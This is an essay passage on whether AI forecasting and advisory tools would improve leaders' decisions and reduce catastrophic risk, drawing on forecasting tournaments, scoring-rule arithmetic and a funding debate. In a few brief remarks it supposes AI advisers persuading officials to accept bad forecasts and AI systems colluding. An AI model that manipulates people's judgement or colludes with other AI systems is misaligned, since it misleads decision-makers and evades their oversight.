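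There is less evidence from the real world. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. In November 2026, experts at the institute still thought the systems were worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and would not guess whether they beat an average smart person. A new benchmark is due within months.

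Li and colleagues' work also suggests that the best forecaster may not be the best adviser. They had four models advise an AI player and compared the resulting plans with plans the player had revised alone. Kimi K3 made the best ordinary forecasts of the four, but its advice lowered the player's average score by 0.66 points. Sol's advice raised it by 1.40 and Opus 5's by 1.28. In one game, the player had mistaken a conditional probability of losing cities for a certainty. Opus 5 corrected this and recommended spending the remaining gold on a single fortified defender, which saved two cities. In another, Sol recommended a precautionary tax to pay for defences, but the attack never came and the tax slowed research. The comparison covered only 36 game worlds, so the ranking of advisers is tentative.

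### Risks that nobody has asked about

Even a perfectly accurate forecast is useless if it answers the wrong question. In the x-risk sheet attached to their Autocast paper, Zou and colleagues argue that forecasting mainly refines the odds of events that people already put between about 5% and 95%. They think it is far more valuable to find a danger that people have ignored. Leaders who never discuss a danger may in effect be giving it a probability of one in ten million when some people would put it at one in ten. They write that putting such a danger on the agenda provides orders of magnitude more information than adjusting a known probability by a few percent.

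The arithmetic supports them if error is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which information theory uses to measure how far a belief is from the true probability. If the true chance is one in ten, correcting a belief of one in ten million gains about 1.29 units. Correcting a belief of 30% when the truth is 33% gains about 0.002, roughly 600 times less. The difference is much smaller under the Brier score, where the expected improvement is 0.01 in the first case and 0.0009 in the second. A forecaster trying to get a good Brier score therefore has little reason to look for neglected dangers.

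This holds only if the people who say one in ten are right. Leaders are right to ignore most of the ideas they ignore, and a tool that raised a hundred alarms to find one real danger might use up the attention leaders need for that danger. Sol's needless tax was a small example of this. A useful tool would also have to rank its warnings.

There is some evidence that AI advisers can at least suggest good options. When Li and colleagues added the advisers' plans to those the AI player had written itself, the best available plan improved by 2.36 points. But they found the best plan by first trying each one in the game, which a leader in a crisis cannot do.

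AI models may also be poor at turning a vague worry into a question anyone can forecast. Good Judgment's *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can't Ask the Right Questions* argues that superforecasters would respond to the models' questions with many requests for clarification. It criticises the questions' wording more than their importance. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a way to find important questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's "conditional trees". Experts name events that would change their minds about some larger issue, and the researchers calculate which would be most informative. The institute tried the method on the long-term risks of AI. It takes a lot of expert labour, and the institute has suggested that language models could do some of it.

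### What happened when governments tried forecasting

Governments have been able to get accurate forecasts from people for over a decade. IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015, which the Good Judgment Project won. US intelligence agencies also ran an internal prediction market in the 2010s, and the British government launched a forecasting platform called Cosmic Bazaar in 2020. The IARPA tournament showed that some methods produce better forecasts than others, but it was not designed to test whether the forecasts changed any official's decisions.

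There are discouraging signs about whether governments will use forecasts. According to *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*, whose author advises decision-makers about the future, Downing Street set up a forecasting operation and then disbanded it. The post lists the usual explanations for why forecasting has not caught on: powerful people dislike having their judgement scored, a good average record means little to someone facing one enormous decision, and public forecasting questions rarely match the secret and specific problems that governments face.

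The post's explanation is that leaders decide what matters before they see any forecast. It quotes Michael Story, who worked in Downing Street, recalling that the prime minister's adviser Dominic Cummings valued explanations over forecasts during the Covid-19 pandemic. An official facing an outbreak wants to know how the virus spreads and what would stop it, as well as how many cases to expect. If that is right, a machine that gives better probabilities improves a part of the process that was not holding governments back.

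AI removes cost as an obstacle to forecasting. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, paid $8 for a forecast that took five minutes, where a team of superforecasters might charge tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks. But people can still easily dismiss a forecast, as Alexander himself did. In an essay about other people's stubbornness, he described asking two AI forecasters about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause his own movement has put much of its money and energy into. They put the chance at 1% and 2.2%. Alexander decided that the question was outside the range where such systems are reliable, and admitted that this was "a bad look".

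He had a better excuse than most, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026, the top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. The treaty forecast was also the wrong kind for his purpose. A donor needs to know how much the money would raise the chance of a treaty, and a low starting chance doesn't settle that.

People do benefit from AI advice when they have nothing at stake. *AI-augmented predictions* reports an experiment in which 991 people answered six forecasting questions. Some could consult an assistant designed to give superforecaster-quality advice, and others had one designed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. Both groups forecast more accurately than a control group with a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions. Oddly, even the flawed assistant helped, perhaps because people discounted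 its worst advice or because talking a question through with a capable model is useful in itself.

Officials may still want to limit the role of such tools. In Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting*, a report on a 2026 conference session, the security expert Juliette Kayyem says that predictive tools should take officials up to the point of decision, and that a human should be responsible for what follows. This guards against handing power to a machine, but people can still misread the forecast.

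### How a leader can misuse a good forecast

Zou and colleagues' x-risk sheet lists several of these mistakes. One is what the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls the delay fallacy, in which a leader puts off a decision until a more reliable forecast arrives. Waiting is sometimes sensible, but it is harmful when a danger is growing. Zou and colleagues point out that preventing a risk early often takes fewer resources, and that by the time all the information is in, it may be too late to act.

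Leaders may also treat a small probability, such as 3%, as zero. But a leader who faces thirty independent dangers of 3% each has about a 60% chance of meeting at least one of them. Forecasts of rare disasters are also the hardest to check. A forecaster who calls a 1% risk impossible worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.0001, so a good record on ordinary questions can hide a habit of ignoring disasters. Lee and colleagues cite an analysis of Freeciv forecasts in which a model badly underestimated downside risk. Civilisations should have ended up with less money than the model's low estimate 10% of the time, but at the longest horizons they did so about half the time.

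Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, can make a forecast increase a leader's confidence more than their knowledge. A related danger is risk compensation, in which people who feel safer behave less carefully. Suppose a system correctly puts the chance of war at 3%, assuming both sides stay cautious. If a president reads this and decides there is room for a bolder threat, that assumption fails and the 3% no longer applies. NASA's managers similarly treated each safe flight as a reason to relax. A conditional forecast would help because it could give one probability of war if both sides stay cautious and another if the president makes the threat.

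Hendrycks and colleagues warned in 2021 that a forecasting tool must present its results carefully to avoid encouraging risk-taking. Yet the Autocast sheet does not tick the box for approaches that depend strongly on human reliability because, Zou and colleagues argue, automated systems will eventually not need human forecasters. They consider the people who make forecasts but overlook the people who read them, even though every mistake in this part of their own list is one that readers make.

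### Advice and persuasion

Hendrycks and Mazeika hope that better advice will also help leaders resist persuasive AI. But an adviser good enough to persuade a sceptical minister could also persuade them to accept a bad forecast.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander expects people to accept a precise probability more readily from an AI system than from a human expert, and to suspect the AI less of political bias. That would make people as much more likely to accept bad forecasts as good ones. He also argues that if AI systems far surpass the best human forecasters, people should worry that they will also far surpass humans at other skills, including persuasion. AI systems that give better advice may therefore also be more persuasive when they are wrong.

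A minister who asks an AI system for a recommendation and its reasons encourages it to be persuasive. The minister's staff and rivals can challenge the advice, but they may have little time to do so in a fast-moving crisis.

A track record offers some protection, because a leader can compare a system's past forecasts with what happened. This works best for ordinary predictions. Nobody can check a forecast about an option the leader rejected, and a warning about a neglected danger may stay unproven for decades. In those cases, the leader has little to judge by except how convincing the argument sounds.

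## How much better judgement would lower the risk of catastrophe

Even if leaders took good advice, it might not lower the risk of catastrophe by much. The people behind the proposal were modest about it themselves. In the companion post of 2022, Hendrycks and a co-author gave each area of safety research one to three dots for importance, neglectedness (how few people work on it) and tractability (how easy it is to make progress). Effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited money, often choose causes by these criteria. The projects in systemic safety got these ratings:

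| Area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better epistemics | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Epistemics got only two dots for importance because it could help people develop and deploy AI well but would not solve any fundamental safety problem on its own.

The other two ratings, for neglectedness and tractability, are out of date, at least for forecasting. They date from 2022, when reportedly few people cared about superforecasting, let alone automating it. Wilson counted 274 bots in Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament, and Astral Codex Ten reports a startup founder's account of an AI system that turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Ordinary forecasting now deserves at most one dot for neglectedness. It deserves three for tractability, since AI systems have matched the best people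 on short-range questions. The old ratings may still fit tools that forecast the effects of a decision or find flaws in a leader's reasoning, which are less advanced and probably attract less commercial money. Better tools don't change the importance rating, which depends on how many catastrophes would begin with a misjudgement.

### A worked estimate

Nobody has measured how much better judgement would reduce the risk, but invented numbers can show what the answer depends on. Suppose that:

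- the chance of a catastrophe is 10%
- 30% of that risk runs through misjudgements that someone could have avoided
- leaders consult a forecasting or advisory tool in half of those cases
- the tool changes one decision in five for the better, which prevents the catastrophe

The risk falls by 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points, from 10% to 9.7%. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, this reduction would save 24 million lives on average. Even a perfect tool that leaders always obeyed would remove only 3 of the 10 percentage points, which fits the authors' view that the work does not address the fundamental problems.

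The benefit would disappear if research on the tool sped up dangerous AI enough to raise the total risk from 10% to 10.3%, an increase too small for anyone to measure. The estimate also ignores cases where the tool's advice turns a good decision into a bad one. Leaders probably make many more choices that avoid disaster than choices that cause it, so even a low rate of bad advice could matter.

A systems-safety engineer would object that multiplying the numbers leaves out feedback and indirect causes, which is the reason Hendrycks and Mazeika give against demanding direct links. For example, a leader who avoids one crisis may face a less suspicious rival in the next, so one good decision could prevent several dangerous ones. The numbers in the chain also affect each other, since a few good warnings might persuade officials to consult the tool more often. This is a fair criticism, but feedback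 can also make things worse if officials come to trust the tool and stop checking its advice.

A benefit that nobody can trace is also hard to test or to rank against other uses of the same money. A reasonable compromise would be to test the earlier steps in the chain, such as whether officials consult a tool and whether they then decide differently, without trying to measure the effect on the risk of catastrophe.

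### The tail-risk objection

A tail risk is a low-probability risk with very large consequences, and existential risk is the extreme case. Nassim Taleb, who writes about extreme events, argues that relying on forecasts leaves people more vulnerable to tail risks and gives them a false sense of security. This is one of the criticisms that Hendrycks and his co-author list. In 2013, Taleb and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research produced the term "superforecaster", wrote about the difference between predicting a yes/no event and being exposed to its consequences. For example, the question "Will a pandemic kill more than a million people?" resolves the same way whether the pandemic kills 1.5 million or 100 million. Autocast's x-risk sheet concedes the objection.

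The Brier score makes the problem worse. If the true probability of an event is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected score is:

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

Under the Brier score, calling a 50% event 60% likely adds (0.6 − 0.5)² = 0.01 to a forecaster's expected penalty, a hundred times the 0.0001 added by calling a 1% event impossible. But for a president, an adviser's rounding a 1% chance of nuclear war down to zero could easily be the worse mistake. Even a long record might not reveal this habit. If a forecaster said 0% for 300 independent events that each had a 1% chance, there would be about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) that none of them happened and the forecaster looked perfect.

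Exaggerated risk estimates are even harder to catch. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything, but one of them never gives a number below 1%. To have a 95% chance of ranking the better forecaster first, an evaluator would need about a trillion forecasts under the Brier score, or about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes much more heavily. A good record on ordinary events is therefore almost no evidence of whether someone overstates a one-in-a-million danger.

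Hendrycks and a co-author note that benchmarks would need decades of historical data to test predictions of tail risks. Such data would help expose forecasters who dismiss rare events, but not those who exaggerate them.

In 2022, Tetlock, Yunzi Lu and Barbara Mellers answered the broader objection, calling the choice between better probability estimates and more awareness of systemic risk a false dichotomy. Forecasting and contingency planning can complement each other. A government can stockpile vaccines without knowing when the next pandemic will come, then use forecasts to decide when to release them. This works only if officials keep the stockpile through years when the forecast risk is low and cutting it would look like an easy way to save money.

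### Forecasts of AI catastrophe

The 10% in the worked estimate was invented, and the best attempt to find a real figure ended in disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants made their own forecasts, then argued in teams and revised them. Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the median forecasts for 2100:

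| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |

If better judgement removed 3% of the extinction risk, as in the worked estimate, it would lower that risk by 0.09 percentage points on the experts' figure and by about 0.01 on the superforecasters'.

Nobody will be able to score these forecasts for decades, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will say. Those who predicted others best also tended to give lower estimates of risk. That could mean the lower estimates are more accurate. But the superforecasters owed their advantage to predicting other superforecasters, and they are a small group who often discuss forecasts together.

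In one study, months of argument changed few minds. In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

Yet the disagreement affected practical choices less than one might expect. When the tournament's organisers asked where an extra $10,000 or 100 extra researchers should go, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. A better forecast is more useful when it would change what someone does, and knowing which group had the right probability would hardly have changed this decision.

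Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reviews 38 of the 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both badly underestimated AI progress. Across four measures of it, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

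Both groups expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, so they weren't too cautious about technology in general. Individual forecasters also did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The institute found no meaningful correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so we can't tell from these results whether 0.38% or 3% is nearer the truth.

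Newer forecasts have been no more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one, a Millennium Prize problem, in September 2026.

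Todd also underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. He predicted that AI models would score 32% by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September. He explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Many other forecasters may have made the same mistake. If so, these misses are closer to one repeated error than to dozens of independent ones. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

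An AI system that only matches superforecasters may share their weakness in forecasting AI, the subject on which a leader worried about AI catastrophe most needs help.

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not use probabilities of extinction by AI to make policy. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but no set of past events resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with the frequency of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory for AI. They argue that these probabilities are therefore guesses expressed as numbers, and they think a government owes people a better justification for restricting their freedom.

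Narayanan and Kapoor do accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, because people can check them. Such forecasts have gone badly wrong, but checking them revealed the errors, and Todd reports that his own forecasts improved once he corrected for them. Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice is harder to defend. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but one reader replied that if they are so uncertain about the risk, they should be equally unsure that restrictions would increase it. They also make a more cautious suggestion, to choose policies that would be useful whether the risk is high or negligible, which doesn't require knowing how likely a catastrophe is.

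### Better judgement for reckless and hostile actors

The worked estimate assumes that leaders who judge better will use their judgement to avoid a catastrophe. But a hostile government could use better forecasts to time an attack or learn which provocations its rivals would tolerate. A reckless leader may also hold back because they overestimate the chance of retaliation, and an accurate forecast would remove that restraint.

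Hendrycks and his co-author considered misuse in related areas. They want research on cyberdefence to favour tools that attackers can't easily repurpose, and research on cooperation to avoid helping AI systems collude. They list three criticisms of work on epistemics, but none concerns who would use it.

Almost everyone wants to avoid a catastrophe, including most hostile governments. If two countries don't want a war but are close to one because each misreads the other, correcting either side's mistake helps both. Better forecasts therefore lower the risk most reliably when they concern a shared danger, and much less reliably when they help one side get its way. But this argument doesn't apply to people who understand the danger and accept it because they would keep most of the gains while everyone shared the losses.

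Competition can put an ordinary company in that position. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that competitive pressure can lead teams to cut corners or ignore troubling signs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two AI companies both know the chance of disaster is 10% if they race, 9% if only one slows down and 4% if both do. A company that slows down alone gives up the market and lowers the risk by only one percentage point. Perfect forecasts would make it clearer that slowing down alone isn't worth it for the company. They might also help the companies negotiate, since both would believe that slowing down together cuts the risk to 4%, but each would still need a way to check that the other had slowed down.

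In 2026, commenters on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disagreed about whether forecasters should advise AI companies. A member of the Swift Centre, which applies forecasting to organisations' decisions, said the Centre had advised leading AI companies. One reader thought this probably did more harm than good, because any work with those companies might speed up dangerous AI. The Swift Centre member couldn't give details but compared the work to testing models for dangerous behaviour. Another reader pointed out that many AI safety projects also work with the companies. That is a good reason not to single out forecasting, but it doesn't show that the advice was beneficial.

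### The funding dispute

The post itself is mainly about money. Marcus, who wrote it and was the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year, argues that effective altruists have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting and have little to show for it. Animal charities can point to hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, and a malaria charity to about 200,000 lives saved, but he sees hardly any decisions that forecasting has demonstrably improved. He thinks forecasters started with a tool they liked and then looked for problems to use it on. Forecasting is also fun, which makes it easy to mistake for useful work.

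Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute and so has an obvious interest, replied that much of its influence is confidential. He said it had informed AI companies' policies on developing more capable models and had advised senior US national security officials. In the one case he could describe publicly, the 2022 tournament's prediction that most AI benchmarks would soon become too easy helped persuade the large funder Coefficient Giving to pay for better ones. Rosenberg admitted that the field's impact was far from what he had hoped. Another commenter objected that influencing a policy isn't the same as improving it. The objection is sound, and it applies to the last number in the worked estimate, which includes only changes for the better.

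A grantmaker at the charity Founders Pledge, also a superforecaster, partly agreed with Marcus. He knew of no important institution that would act differently if a forecast were 65% rather than 63%. But when he investigated a grant for a forecasting team at a security think tank, almost everyone he spoke to valued the forecasts less than the work of producing them, which forced people to ask useful questions, break down their reasoning and bring disagreements into the open. If they are right, an AI system that delivers a number in five minutes could skip the most valuable part. A tool that questioned officials about their reasoning might preserve more of it.

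In the discussion on LessWrong, Eli Lifland, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, agreed that the record of tournament-style forecasting wasn't great. He was more excited about detailed work like the scenario, whose main value is new ways of thinking about a problem. Marcus answered that the scenario's aggressive predictions would make AI safety advocates look silly. But by October, Todd reported that events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. The predictions Marcus singled out are for 2027 and later, so he may still be right about those.

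Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March, though it still makes forecasting grants through other funds, including one for AI. It supports this work because it thinks many decisions about national security and public health rest on vague language. An official who hears "probably" can't tell whether the speaker means 60% or 90%, and nobody can later check how good the judgement was. The funder thinks this matters most for AI and biotechnology, where errors could be disastrous. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered between $100,000 and $1 million for AI models that would make forecasts more accurate or relevant.

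Rosenberg expects AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and faster. Officials could give the AI confidential documents and ask it the exact question they face, and researchers could run far more conditional forecasts than a human panel could handle. This would address much of the complaint about cost, but not the complaint that forecasts don't improve decisions. The economist Eva Vivalt, who helps run a platform for forecasting the results of social science studies, wrote in the Forum discussion that she was planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decision-making.
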